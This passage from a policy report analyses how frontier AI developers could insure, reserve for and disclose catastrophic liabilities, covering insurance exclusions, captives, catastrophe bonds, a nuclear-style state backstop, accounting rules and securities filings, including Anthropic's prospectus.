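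OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, according to the same report. This practice, often called self-insurance, transfers no risk to anyone else. Setting aside $5 billion for claims might stop a developer from spending the money on chips, but the developer would still be exposed to the same losses.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is the largest loss on which there is any evidence, and accounts differ on who paid for it. CSIS says that Anthropic agreed to pay from its balance sheet. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, says that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) says it is unclear how much Anthropic will pay directly. Sellers reported that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that insurance did not fully cover the settlement, which fits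 Semafor's version best and suggests that insurers paid something. The gross loss is public, but none of these accounts gives the split, so Anthropic's share could be, for example, $200 million or $1.4 billion.

### The market in 2026

In 2026, many insurers obtained the right to exclude AI from coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 1. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions in 49 states, according to a review that Bloomberg Law cites without saying who did it. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed exclusions and that state regulators approved over 80% of requests.

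The number of exclusion filings overstates how much cover has disappeared, because one group may file through several subsidiaries in dozens of states and some insurers have not used the exclusions they filed. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusions. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about uninsurable AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop, as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about ordinary claims, but a growing market for $25 million policies would do little for a developer facing a $10 billion loss.

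Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered one since 2018 that pays when a model performs worse than an agreed level. Armilla sells liability cover of up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells up to $50 million to companies that pass an audit of their AI agents. Most buyers are businesses that use models or build on them. Even if a frontier developer could combine 20 of the largest policies, it would have $1 billion of cover, or 0.2% of a $500 billion loss.

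Trout and colleagues think that companies deploying AI agents could get insurance towers (coverage layered across several insurers) in the billions by 2030, provided insurers share data and agree on standards. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC, which would profit from that market.

Surveys of what insurers cover have produced very different results. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 AI risks with eight standard types of corporate insurance. CSIS reports that the association marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. In a May 2026 mapping study, Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found insurers' public positions on 461 combinations, and insurers claimed to offer cover in 53% of those. But 14 of the 26 items were products designed to cover AI, and the researchers relied largely on marketing material,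 so they call their count of covered risks an upper bound.

Insurers also don't necessarily cover what goes wrong most often. A companion paper compared the products with 3,054 public incidents. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy that had caused none of the recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

None of the products in the mapping study covers the failure of one widely used model across many policyholders at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market for business access to foundation models, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers cannot spread a risk that hits most of their customers together. Leung and colleagues find that such losses also have no clear maximum and would require a higher premium than any customer would plausibly pay. The other uninsured threats they examined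 either need better security or raise old disputes about whether insurers should pay for deliberate acts.

For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start with an upstream model provider. A business with such a loss would be uninsured for it and would have more reason to sue the developer, unless its contract barred the claim. The developer's exposure could therefore grow because its customers had less coverage, even if its models stayed the same.

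### Whether insurers make developers safer

Supporters of compulsory insurance expect insurers to act as private regulators as well as pay compensation. A company that pays for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and turn the worst away. US insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and building codes later adopted many of its standards. Insurers' engineers also inspected factories after states made employers insure their workers. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, although better machinery contributed.

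Insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful, since the policyholder no longer pays for all its own accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurers reduce harm overall only when their inspections and conditions prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. He thinks they are most likely to do this for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers, because companies face little market penalty for those accidents and managers tend to underestimate them.

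Cyber insurance is the most discouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS discusses, found that insurers competed on price, checked their customers' security superficially and reimbursed ransoms, which arguably financed more attacks. CSIS replies that cyber insurers had no reliable way to inspect their customers' systems, and it recommends licensing independent organizations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed that idea, sponsored the CSIS paper. CSIS's explanation is plausible, but it implies that insurance improves safety only where someone has already found a reliable way to inspect the systems being insured.

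Low coverage limits weaken insurers' incentive to make disasters less severe. Insurers with only $300 million at stake would gain from a safeguard that prevented a disaster, but not from one that reduced its cost from $500 billion to $1 billion. Trout and colleagues also concede that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse, including ransomware and engineered epidemics.

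### Captives, mutuals and compulsory cover

The next table applies several proposals to the hypothetical developer's $500 billion loss. It assumes full legal liability and ignores premiums. Each developer puts $10 billion into the captive or the five-member mutual. Compulsory cover is $20 billion, roughly the most that Trout thought insurers could provide for one firm. The bond is worth $0.5 billion. The nuclear-style scheme has $0.5 billion of insurance and a $20 billion pool, which five developers fund equally, and it caps their liability there.

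| Arrangement | Insurers and bond investors | The developer | Other developers | Victims and the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new scheme | $0.3bn | $130bn | $0 | $369.7bn |
| Pure captive | $0.3bn | $130bn | $0 | $369.7bn |
| Industry mutual | $0.3bn | $130bn | $40bn | $329.7bn |
| Compulsory cover | $20bn | $130bn | $0 | $350bn |
| Catastrophe bond | $0.8bn | $130bn | $0 | $369.2bn |
| Nuclear-style scheme | $0.5bn | $4bn | $16bn | $479.5bn |

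A pure captive insures only its owner. According to CSIS, which calls a captive "a balance sheet partition", Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored them. A captive makes no difference in the table because the $10 billion already belonged to the developer, but it could help victims in a bankruptcy by keeping that money away from suppliers and lenders. The captive would report to any reinsurer that took on part of its risk and, usually in confidence, to the insurance regulator that licensed it, so investors and the public might learn nothing.

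In an industry mutual, or group captive, developers would own an insurer together and cover one another. Trout and colleagues consider one such mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, critical to how US nuclear operators police themselves. Each AI developer would have to show the mutual's underwriters its test results, security arrangements and incident records. Each developer would also have a reason to press its rivals to be careful, since their accidents would cost it money.

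Those rivals might not want to share their secrets with an insurer that their competitors partly own, even if its staff promised confidentiality. A pool of five members also spreads risk poorly, particularly if they use similar methods and face the same attackers. A single $500 billion disaster would empty the fund and leave the other four without cover when they were most likely to need it.

Trout doubts that developers would form a mutual without legal pressure. He proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic losses only, designed to encourage them to form a mutual or use one specialized insurer. The law would bar pure captives, because a developer could use one to meet the requirement with its own money without any outsider examining the risk. The developer would have to answer the insurer's questions and prove to a regulator that it had cover. But the regulator might see only a certificate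 unless the law also gave it access to the insurer's assessment.

A mandate fails if nobody will sell the required cover, because it then becomes a ban on developing frontier models. If there were only one insurer, no competitor could undercut an inflated premium or expose a careless assessment.

### What the price of a catastrophe bond would reveal

Catastrophe bonds would draw on investors' money instead of insurers'. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that investors place money with a separate legal entity and that the developer pay them a yearly coupon. If a defined AI disaster occurred, the money would go towards the losses. The coupon would include a surcharge tied to a Catastrophic Risk Index, which would rate each developer's safety practices. This proposal would require more public disclosure than the others, because developers would have to publish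 technical and operational risk measures and admit outside auditors.

The bonds would provide little coverage. The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would raise $350 million to $500 million, or $70 million to $100 million per developer, which is less than OpenAI's reported insurance. The proposal suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would cover only 1% of a $500 billion loss.

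Choosing what triggers a payout may be harder than raising the money. A payout based on court-awarded damages would reflect losses accurately, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would release money quickly, but it might cause no loss, or might not occur in a real disaster. A threshold for industry-wide losses would avoid disputes over whose model was responsible, but it would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful. Leung and colleagues attribute the absence of AI catastrophe bonds to the lack of an accepted trigger.

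Supporters hope that bond trading would reveal investors' estimates of extreme AI risk. AI Frontiers argues that even unsold bonds would suggest a higher risk than developers or regulators had assumed. Trout and colleagues are skeptical because investors know far less about the risk than the developer does.

The price would be hard to interpret even if investors were well informed. A 12% coupon implies an expected loss of 4% a year if investors demand an extra return of twice the expected loss, but only 2% if they demand five times. Both multiples are within the historical range that AI Frontiers gives. Observers see only the coupon, so they cannot tell how much of it reflects the expected loss and how much reflects investors' dislike of an unfamiliar risk.

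A single bond's price also tells observers almost nothing about how bad a disaster could get, because investors can't lose more than they put in. Observers would need bonds with different triggers to estimate the tail index. In the earlier Pareto example, losses exceed $100 billion about once in 500,000 years if the index is 2, and about once in 1,260 years if it is 0.7. Investors in a bond that wiped out their principal above $100 billion would expect to lose 0.0002% of their money a year in the first case and 0.08% in the second. They would probably demand a coupon far above either figure, so the price would hardly show which index they believed.

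The developer's private knowledge makes bond prices even harder to interpret. Suppose half of developers have a 1% chance a year of triggering their bonds and half have a 5% chance, but investors cannot tell them apart. Investors would charge everyone for a 3% risk, plus their usual margin. The safer developers might find this too expensive and withdraw, and the price would then rise to reflect the riskier ones that remained. AI would appear to have become more dangerous, although only the mix of issuers had changed. An unsold bond is just as ambiguous, because investors may have feared a disaster, distrusted the trigger or lacked the information to judge.

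A law requiring every developer to issue the same bond would stop the safer ones from withdrawing, and audited disclosures would give investors more information. Differences in bond prices might then be useful evidence of the developers' relative safety. But the prices could not replace the disclosures, because they would be only as reliable as the disclosures they were based on.

### A state backstop on the nuclear model

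Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of the cost of a US nuclear accident, reactor operators collectively pay about the next $13 billion, and the government is the backstop for losses beyond that. Trout and colleagues credit the scheme with giving insurers the confidence to enter the market. CSIS recommends a version for AI with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, figures it attributes to Trout and colleagues.

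The loss left to victims and the state depends heavily on whether developers remain liable above the pool. Price-Anderson caps operators' liability at the top of the industry layer. With the same kind of cap and a $20 billion pool, the hypothetical developer's share of a $500 billion loss would fall from $130 billion to $4 billion, and victims and the state would bear $109.8 billion more than with no scheme. Victims might still be better off, because the state would have promised to pay them, but taxpayers would cover losses that the developer could have afforded. If the developer instead remained liable until its money ran out, victims and the state would bear $353.5 billion.

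In return for its promise, the government could demand premiums, security standards and access to developers' risk assessments. Trout and colleagues suggest that it could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of the models. Most of this information would pass between developers, insurers and officials. The public would know the size of each layer from the statute, but not necessarily how likely a loss was to reach the government's layer.

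The nuclear model fits AI poorly in one important respect, because an AI catastrophe could be harder to identify than a nuclear accident. CSIS notes that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites under one regulator, and that an accident would happen in one place. A defective model could cause losses at thousands of companies, and someone would have to certify that they added up to a single AI catastrophe. Merck, a drug company, litigated for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and settled only in January 2024.

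CSIS therefore wants Congress to define the event, the loss threshold and the certifying official in advance. It also wants the government to collect data on AI incidents before committing any money, because nobody can yet say how much the promise is likely to cost.

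## How insurers report reserves, reinsurance and extreme losses, and whether AI developers could do the same

Accounting rules don't allow AI developers or insurers to spread the cost of a future disaster over the years before it happens. For example, a developer that expects a $10 billion disaster once a century, and cannot insure it, can't record an expense of $100 million every year. Insurers have had to find other ways to tell outsiders about losses that have not happened yet, and a developer could copy some of them.

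### Why the accounts leave out future disasters

Under ASC 450, the US standard on uncertain losses, a company records a liability only if it has probably already suffered the loss by the balance sheet date and can reasonably estimate the amount. The standard sets no percentages, but *Loss Contingencies and Commitments*, by the accounting firm Deloitte, says that "probable" means at least 70% and that companies in practice treat 10% or less as "remote". A 1-in-1,000-year loss is far below both figures. Even a future disaster that was 99% likely would stay off the balance sheet, because it hasn't happened yet.

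The standard gives the example of a company with a fleet of vehicles. The company knows its drivers will probably injure people next year and may be able to estimate the cost closely, but it cannot record that cost until the accidents happen. A developer that has released a model is in much the same position.

Whether a loss appears on the balance sheet therefore depends on when the damage happens. Suppose the hypothetical developer's financial year ends on December 31, and a flaw in its model causes $10 billion of damage on December 20. The developer would have to record a liability for that year even if nobody sued until March, provided that it would probably have to pay and could estimate the amount. If the damage happened on January 5 instead, the December balance sheet would include no liability for it. The developer would probably still have to describe the loss in a note, because the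 accounts would otherwise mislead readers. Deloitte suggests that a company in this position consider adding figures that show its finances as if the loss had occurred before the year ended.

The recorded amount can also be far below the likely cost. If a company can estimate only a range, and no figure within it is a better estimate than any other, it records the lowest. In the standard's example, a company that expects to pay between $10 million and $35 million over a patent records $10 million and discloses that it could lose $25 million more. A developer facing claims of between $1 billion and $100 billion would record $1 billion and disclose the possible further loss of $99 billion in a note. Scott Taub, then a senior accountant at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said in 2004 that he was surprised how often companies recorded zero until they announced a large settlement.

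Companies outside the United States mostly follow international standards, which lead to the same result. Under IAS 37, a company records a provision when it will probably have to pay to settle an obligation it already has. The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (2026) excludes future operating losses because the company has no obligation for them at the end of the reporting period. "Probable" means only more likely than not under these rules, but even with this lower threshold, a company cannot record a provision for an event that hasn't happened yet. The IASB, which writes the standard, is revising it, and its proposals keep a "past-event condition", according to its *Cover paper* (2026).

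Companies can disclose a risk in the notes to their accounts without recording a liability for it. Under ASC 450, a company must describe a loss in the notes if there is a reasonable possibility that it has already occurred. The standard doesn't require companies to disclose uninsured risks, but it states that such disclosure "is not discouraged". An AI developer could therefore publish an estimate of its retained exposure in its next accounts without a rule change.

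US companies without insurance could record a yearly charge for future losses until 1975, when the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) banned the practice. In 1982, after the Three Mile Island accident, Jorgensen and Mano complained in the subtitle of their paper *FASB Statement No. 5* that the board had eliminated valuable disclosure along with these accruals.

The board later proposed that companies disclose some remote contingencies that could have a severe impact, and that they ignore possible insurance recoveries when judging that impact. It then postponed the change, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Financial Accounting Standards Board Opts to Postpone Changes to Contingencies Disclosure*. The proposal concerned existing disputes and claims, so it would not have covered an AI disaster that had yet to happen. Still, it came closer to what a catastrophe statement would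 need, since companies could no longer have left out a ruinous loss merely because it was unlikely or an insurer might pay.

Victims lose little from the ban itself, because recording an expense does not set money aside. A developer that recorded an expense of $100 million a year for ten years would show a liability of $1 billion, but it would have no more cash than if it had recorded nothing. It could also use the liability to smooth its reported profits, by recording more in good years and reversing earlier charges in bad ones.

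### Why insurers depend on capital

Insurers had a better argument for recording disaster losses in advance, because they collect premiums for them every year. Suppose an insurer collects $10 million a year to cover an earthquake that happens once in 50 years and costs $500 million. Without a catastrophe reserve, it reports a $10 million profit in each of the first 49 years and a $490 million loss in the fiftieth. By the early 1970s, several US insurers were setting aside part of each year's income for this reason, as the SEC's *Accounting Series Release No. 134* (1973) describes.

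US accounting rules now forbid insurers from setting aside reserves for catastrophes that have not yet happened, because most policies are too short for insurers to reasonably estimate catastrophe losses over their term. If no earthquake happens before the policies expire, the insurer owes nothing. Deloitte calls the question one of the most controversial in the standard, since insurers do estimate these losses when they set premiums.

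Some countries have allowed or required insurers to build up catastrophe reserves from premiums, up to a set limit, according to Better Regulation's *Catastrophe and equalisation provisions*. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 4 Insurance Contracts* notes that international standards ruled out these reserves for contracts that don't yet exist. Arch Capital, a Bermuda insurer, applied the US rule in its annual report for 2022, stating that its loss reserves include no allowance for future events, according to a copy of the filing on CapEdge.

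Insurers therefore have to pay for future catastrophes out of capital. An insurer with $10 billion of assets, $6 billion of reserves for past claims and no other debts has $4 billion of capital. Hurricane claims of $3 billion would leave it with $1 billion of capital, but claims of $5 billion would make it insolvent, because it already owes the $6 billion of reserves to other policyholders.

The same distinction applies to the hypothetical developer's $130 billion of assets. If it owed $40 billion to lenders and suppliers, its capital would be only $90 billion.

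Companies can absorb very large losses if they hold capital for that purpose. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* covers 20 of the largest reinsurers. S&P expects 19 of them to keep their current scores for capital and earnings even after natural disasters on a scale expected once in 250 years. It also thinks the group's capital could still meet S&P's strictest standard after industry-wide losses of more than $300 billion.

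In October 2001 the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, tried to bring back catastrophe reserves. It adopted a plan that would let insurers set money aside before a disaster and postpone tax on it, if Congress changed the tax code. Cleary and Boutchee's *Reserving for Catastrophes* explains that each insurer could choose whether to take part. It could set aside at most its premiums in each line of business multiplied by a fixed factor, such as 0.6 for home insurance. The target for the whole industry was $40 billion.

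This plan would have set money aside, but Cleary and Boutchee state that the reserve would not measure the most that a catastrophe could cost an insurer. Similarly, if an AI developer had a $5 billion disaster fund, outsiders could not tell from the fund whether the developer expected to need $5 billion or $500 billion.

But the fixed factors made insurers comparable. Cleary and Boutchee applied them to the 2000 accounts of 12 real companies, identified only by letter. Company L, with $22 million of premiums, could have set aside about 1.3 times its capital. Company I, with $120 million of premiums, could have set aside almost nothing, because it sold hardly any of the relevant policies. Since every company used the same factors, the gap reflected differences in their businesses, not their choice of model. Without a similar rule, each AI developer could choose its own tail index, which would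 make their estimates hard to compare.

### What insurers tell outsiders

Insurers instead report their exposure to future losses in several separate documents, many of which only regulators see.

| Disclosure | What it covers | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU solvency report | Capital held, and capital needed to survive a 1-in-200-year loss | The public |
| Own-risk assessment | The insurer's own view of its risks and future capital needs | Regulators |
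| US reinsurance schedule | What each reinsurer owes, including overdue amounts | Regulators and the public |
| Probable maximum loss | Estimated losses at chosen return periods | Investors, if the insurer publishes it |
| Lloyd's disaster scenarios | Each syndicate's loss in the same imagined events | Lloyd's, which publishes the scenarios |

European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. The EU's Solvency II rules require them to publish an annual solvency and financial condition report comparing the capital they hold with the capital they need. An insurer that needs $2 billion and holds $4 billion reports a ratio of 200%. Readers can learn a good deal from the ratio about the insurer's ability to survive a bad year, but very little about how large a loss would ruin it.

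In an own-risk assessment, an insurer's board is meant to consider all the risks that could threaten the business, including any that the standard formula handles badly. The board sends the assessment to its regulator in confidence, which makes it easier to admit that a model is weak or that a planned expansion could leave the company short of capital. But investors and policyholders can't check what the board admitted.

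Reinsurance schedules help readers judge whether an insurer's reinsurers will pay. If an insurer passes on $700 million of a $1 billion loss, it reports a net loss of $300 million, but it will pay the whole $1 billion if its reinsurers fail. US insurers therefore list what individual reinsurers owe them, and how much is overdue, in Schedule F of their annual statements. Regulators can reduce an insurer's reported capital if it relies on reinsurers that pay late or haven't provided enough collateral. If an AI developer reports only a $300 million insurance limit, readers can't make a similar adjustment for the risk that its insurers won't pay.

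A probable maximum loss is a point on the exceedance curve, such as the loss from Florida hurricanes that an insurer expects to exceed once in 100 years. Despite the name, actual losses can be larger. Some insurers publish these figures in their annual reports for several regions and return periods, often after deducting reinsurance. The gross figure is also useful because it shows how much the insurer depends on reinsurers paying their share.

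Cleary and Boutchee's worked example for the NAIC plan shows why readers need both gross and net losses. An insurer has gross losses of $1,350 and recovers $800, which leaves a net loss of $550. The regulators would use the gross figure to judge whether the disaster was large enough for the insurer to draw on its reserve, and the net figure to limit how much it could take. An AI developer could likewise report gross losses to show the danger to society and net losses to show the danger to the company.

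Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors called syndicates insure risks, asks its syndicates to estimate their losses in a common set of disasters. The scenarios include hurricanes, earthquakes and terrorist attacks, and Lloyd's describes each one in enough detail for syndicates to work out which of their policies would pay out. Lloyd's can then add up the estimates and see whether too many syndicates are exposed to the same event.

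Trout and colleagues want Lloyd's, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority and the US Federal Insurance Office to commission or prompt similar scenarios for AI. Their proposal concerns insurers' exposure, but developers could answer the same questions. If insurers expected to pay $2 billion after a particular attack and developers were counting on $10 billion of insurance, comparing their answers would reveal the disagreement before the attack.

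Insurers that use the same scenarios can still make the same mistakes. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Return Cat Return Guidelines for Consultation*, which set out a catastrophe return that insurers would file from the end of 2011, warned about the industry's heavy reliance on outside firms' catastrophe models. If those models underestimated losses, many insurers could be short of capital at once. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a single popular consultant could lead many of them to underestimate their risks at the same time.

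### A one-page statement for a developer

The illustrative statement below adapts these disclosures to the hypothetical developer. It uses the earlier Pareto example, in which losses above $1 billion happen once in 50 years on average, and assumes the developer is legally liable for the whole loss. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| 1-in-1,000-year loss | Tail index 2 | Tail index 1 | Tail index 0.7 |
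|---|---|---|---|
| Gross loss | 4.5 | 20.0 | 72.2 |
| Insurance limit | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Left if all the insurance pays | 4.2 | 19.7 | 71.9 |
| Insurance lost to an exclusion | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Insurance lost because an insurer fails | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Insurance received | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Left after insurance received | 4.4 | 19.9 | 72.1 |
| Assets available | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Retained exposure | 4.4 | 19.9 | 60 |
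| Loss borne by others | 0 | 0 | 12.1 |
| Return period of a loss that exhausts the assets | 180,000 years | 3,000 years | 880 years |

The insurance lines leave out the developer's $25 million retention. They assume an exclusion removes the $150 million top layer of its insurance tower and the primary insurer fails without paying its $50 million. They also assume the developer pays that $50 million itself so that the $100 million layer above still pays. The assets line is $130 billion minus the $70 billion of computing bills the developer would owe over the following year.

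The choice of tail index matters far more than the insurance. Lowering the index from 2 to 0.7 adds $67.7 billion to the loss left after insurance, more than 200 times the insurance limit. The exclusion and the failed insurer together add only $0.2 billion. The lines reporting them would be more useful to a developer with much more insurance, or to the customers of a small developer.

The choice of assets figure changes the result only in the worst column. With the full $130 billion available, the developer could pay the 1-in-1,000-year loss at all three indices and would report that others bore none of it. After the developer paid a year of computing bills, others would bear $12.1 billion of that loss at an index of 0.7. The statement should therefore give both asset figures, or at least explain which bills the developer has subtracted.

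The last row is based on what insurers call a reverse stress test, which starts with the company's failure and works back to how often an event that bad would happen. This is useful because no single return period suits every developer. In the example, the return period ranges from 880 to 180,000 years, depending on the index.

Copying the European return period of 1 in 200 years would be a mistake. At that return period, the gross loss is $2 billion, $4 billion or $7.2 billion at the three indices. The developer's $130 billion would cover the largest of these 18 times over, so the developer could report a higher solvency ratio than most insurers. But at 1 in 10,000 years and an index of 0.7, the same company would leave others to bear about $1.8 trillion in losses.

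The page would also need notes on its other assumptions, including the frequency of large losses. If losses above $1 billion were three times as frequent as the developer assumed, the gross loss at an index of 0.7 would rise from $72 billion to about $347 billion, and others would bear $287 billion of it. The developer should also state in the notes whether the gross loss includes wider economic damage. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown.

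A developer that could choose a single column would have an obvious reason to choose an index of 2. The simplest remedy is to make every developer report all three, just as the NAIC's plan gave every insurer the same factors. The columns could all still be wrong, but no developer could look safer than its competitors just by assuming a thinner tail.

### Whether the format suits AI

The format's most serious weakness is the lack of past AI catastrophes to learn from, and data on smaller incidents soon go out of date. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, or increases eightfold in a year. A statement published in January could describe systems much weaker than those in use by December, so a developer would have to update it with each major release.

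Terrorism insurers faced a similar problem after September 11, 2001. They had few large attacks to learn from, and attackers change their methods. Insurers and modelling firms responded partly by estimating how much insurers would lose if an attack happened, without relying on a precise estimate of how often attacks would happen. For example, an insurer could add up the insurance it had sold within a few hundred metres of a landmark and estimate the damage from a bomb of a given size.

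This works because an insurer's contracts limit what it can lose. If it has sold 1,000 policies with limits of $10 million each, it knows that claims cannot exceed $10 billion, even if it has no idea how likely an attack is. A developer can cap its liability to customers in its contracts, but it has no contract with a stranger who dies in an epidemic, so its contracts do not limit the gross loss.

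Governments also took over much of the extreme risk from terrorism insurers. Trout and colleagues write that the collapse of terrorism cover after the attacks halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. *Catastrophe Risk*, a comparison of US and European approaches by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that the state provides a guarantee in countries with national terrorism insurance programmes. Terrorism insurance is therefore a good precedent for reporting losses by scenario, but a poor one for expecting private companies to estimate and pay for the full range of extreme losses.

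Cyber insurers first had to find out what they had already promised to cover. The 2017 NotPetya attack led to claims under policies written without cyberattacks in mind. Lloyd's responded by requiring property reinsurance contracts to state clearly whether they covered cyber losses, and the rule applied to all such business by 2020, according to Leung and colleagues. Developers could take the same step before anyone has a reliable loss model, by listing which policies expressly cover AI, which exclude it and which don't mention it.

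Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers pool reports of AI incidents, as they have begun to do for cyberattacks, and use tests of AI systems in place of some of the missing claims history. Tests could help insurers estimate how often ordinary failures happen, for example by showing that an agent makes a serious error in one of every 10,000 test transactions. But they won't show whether the worst error would cost $1 million or $100 billion, so they leave the tail index almost as uncertain as before.

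Correlated failures also make this difficult, but a developer can at least count the customers that depend on each model and report what they use it for. In the earlier example, a flaw in a model shared by 1,000 companies cost $100 billion. If 400 of them used another model without the flaw, the loss would fall to $60 billion. A developer could publish these counts by industry even if it could not estimate the probability of the flaw. It would need its customers' help to estimate the cost, because it may not know whether a hospital uses its model to schedule cleaners or to calculate drug doses.

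Nobody licenses AI developers based on their solvency, and experience with cyber and terrorism insurance doesn't show how to fill that gap. When an insurer's capital falls too low, a regulator can stop it from selling new policies or take control of it. The NAIC's plan would also have let a state insurance commissioner order a company to release its catastrophe reserve to prevent insolvency. A developer whose statement showed others bearing $12.1 billion would face no such intervention and could release its next model immediately.

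Insurers' customers also have a direct reason to care about solvency, because they are buying the insurer's ability to pay. A developer's customers are buying a model, and most potential victims aren't customers. A legislature could create some of the pressure to stay solvent that developers lack by making them file the statement before releasing a model and letting a regulator demand more insurance or capital. The regulator would then have to choose a return period and tail index. In the example, that choice alone could determine whether the developer had more than enough money or far too little.

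## What developers tell investors

An AI developer must file a prospectus describing the risks before it can sell shares to the public in the United States, although it can release a model there without showing anyone how it would pay for a disaster. Securities law covers risks to the investment, so a company has to describe a catastrophe only insofar as it could cost shareholders money. In the earlier $500 billion example, most of the loss fell on other people.

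### What the rules require

Most of the relevant rules are in Regulation S-K, the SEC's instructions on what companies must put in their filings. Item 105 requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky and to explain how each one affects the company. Risks that could apply to any company go at the end, under a separate heading. If the discussion exceeds 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. Item 105 doesn't require the company to give a probability or an amount for any risk.

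Item 303, which covers management's discussion of the company's finances, requires managers to describe known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue, income or cash. "Reasonably likely" is a lower threshold than "more likely than not" but higher than "remote". A developer's computing bills clearly meet it, but a 1-in-1,000-year disaster almost certainly doesn't, even if it would end the company.

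Both rules depend on materiality, the test of whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. In *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 case about a company that had denied being in merger talks, the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size relative to the company. The product of the two is a useful guide, though courts don't simply multiply them. Suppose the hypothetical developer has a market value of $1.5 trillion, and any loss above $130.3 billion wipes out its shareholders. In the earlier Pareto example, a loss that large happens about once in 850,000 years at a tail index of 2. It therefore costs shareholders an average of about $1.8 million a year, which hardly any investor would care about. At an index of 0.7, it happens about once in 1,500 years and costs them an average of $1 billion a year. The developer's lawyers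 can't determine whether the risk is material without assuming a tail index, but they can avoid the question by including a warning without numbers.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can recover losses from a company whose prospectus contained a material falsehood or omission, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The banks that underwrite the offering are also liable unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

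In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings. A developer that published a loss estimate in its first prospectus would have less protection if the estimate proved too low. It would still have some, because the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion in a prospectus isn't false just because it proves wrong. The Court also held that a company can be liable if it misleads investors by omitting facts about the opinion's basis, which gives a developer a legal reason to publish its assumptions alongside any estimate.

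Shareholders can recover at most the offering price under Section 11. Anthropic raised about $79.4 billion in its listing, so claims over the shares it sold could reach roughly that amount after a disaster. In a bankruptcy, those claims would rank behind those of victims and suppliers. Outside bankruptcy, a settlement with shareholders could use up money that victims would need later.

A company can also face lawsuits or fines for warning that something might happen when it already has. Facebook told investors in its annual report for 2016 that improper access to users' data could damage its reputation, although it knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already obtained such data. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over that wording. The Supreme Court took up Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Another appeals court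 had taken a more lenient view in 2015, in a case against the restaurant company Yum! Brands, reasoning that readers understand risk factors to be about the future. The SEC has taken the stricter view. In 2024 it fined the technology company Unisys $4 million, partly for describing cyberattacks as hypothetical after hackers had broken into its systems.

These cases encourage AI developers to report incidents. They give developers little reason to disclose estimates of catastrophic risk, because a company doesn't mislead investors by calling a disaster hypothetical if it hasn't happened.

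In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, asked for comments on an overhaul of Regulation S-K, the SEC's disclosure rules, intended to focus them on material information. An overhaul could make filings more useful if it replaced generic warnings with amounts and assumptions, but if it only shortened the risk factors, it might remove the few facts they contain.

### What Anthropic put numbers on

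Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. It published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it on November 2, and its shares began trading on November 19. Investors therefore had 24 days to read the filing before trading began. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that the filing was about 240,000 words long, including 69,800 words about risks.

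The table shows which parts of a catastrophe calculation a reader could take from the filing. "None reported" means the news, legal and insurance coverage discussed here cites no figure from the filing.

| Item | Amount | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments | $131.7bn on June 30 | How much would be left for victims after a disaster |
| Cloud computing agreements | About $450bn | What suppliers could claim if Anthropic stopped paying |
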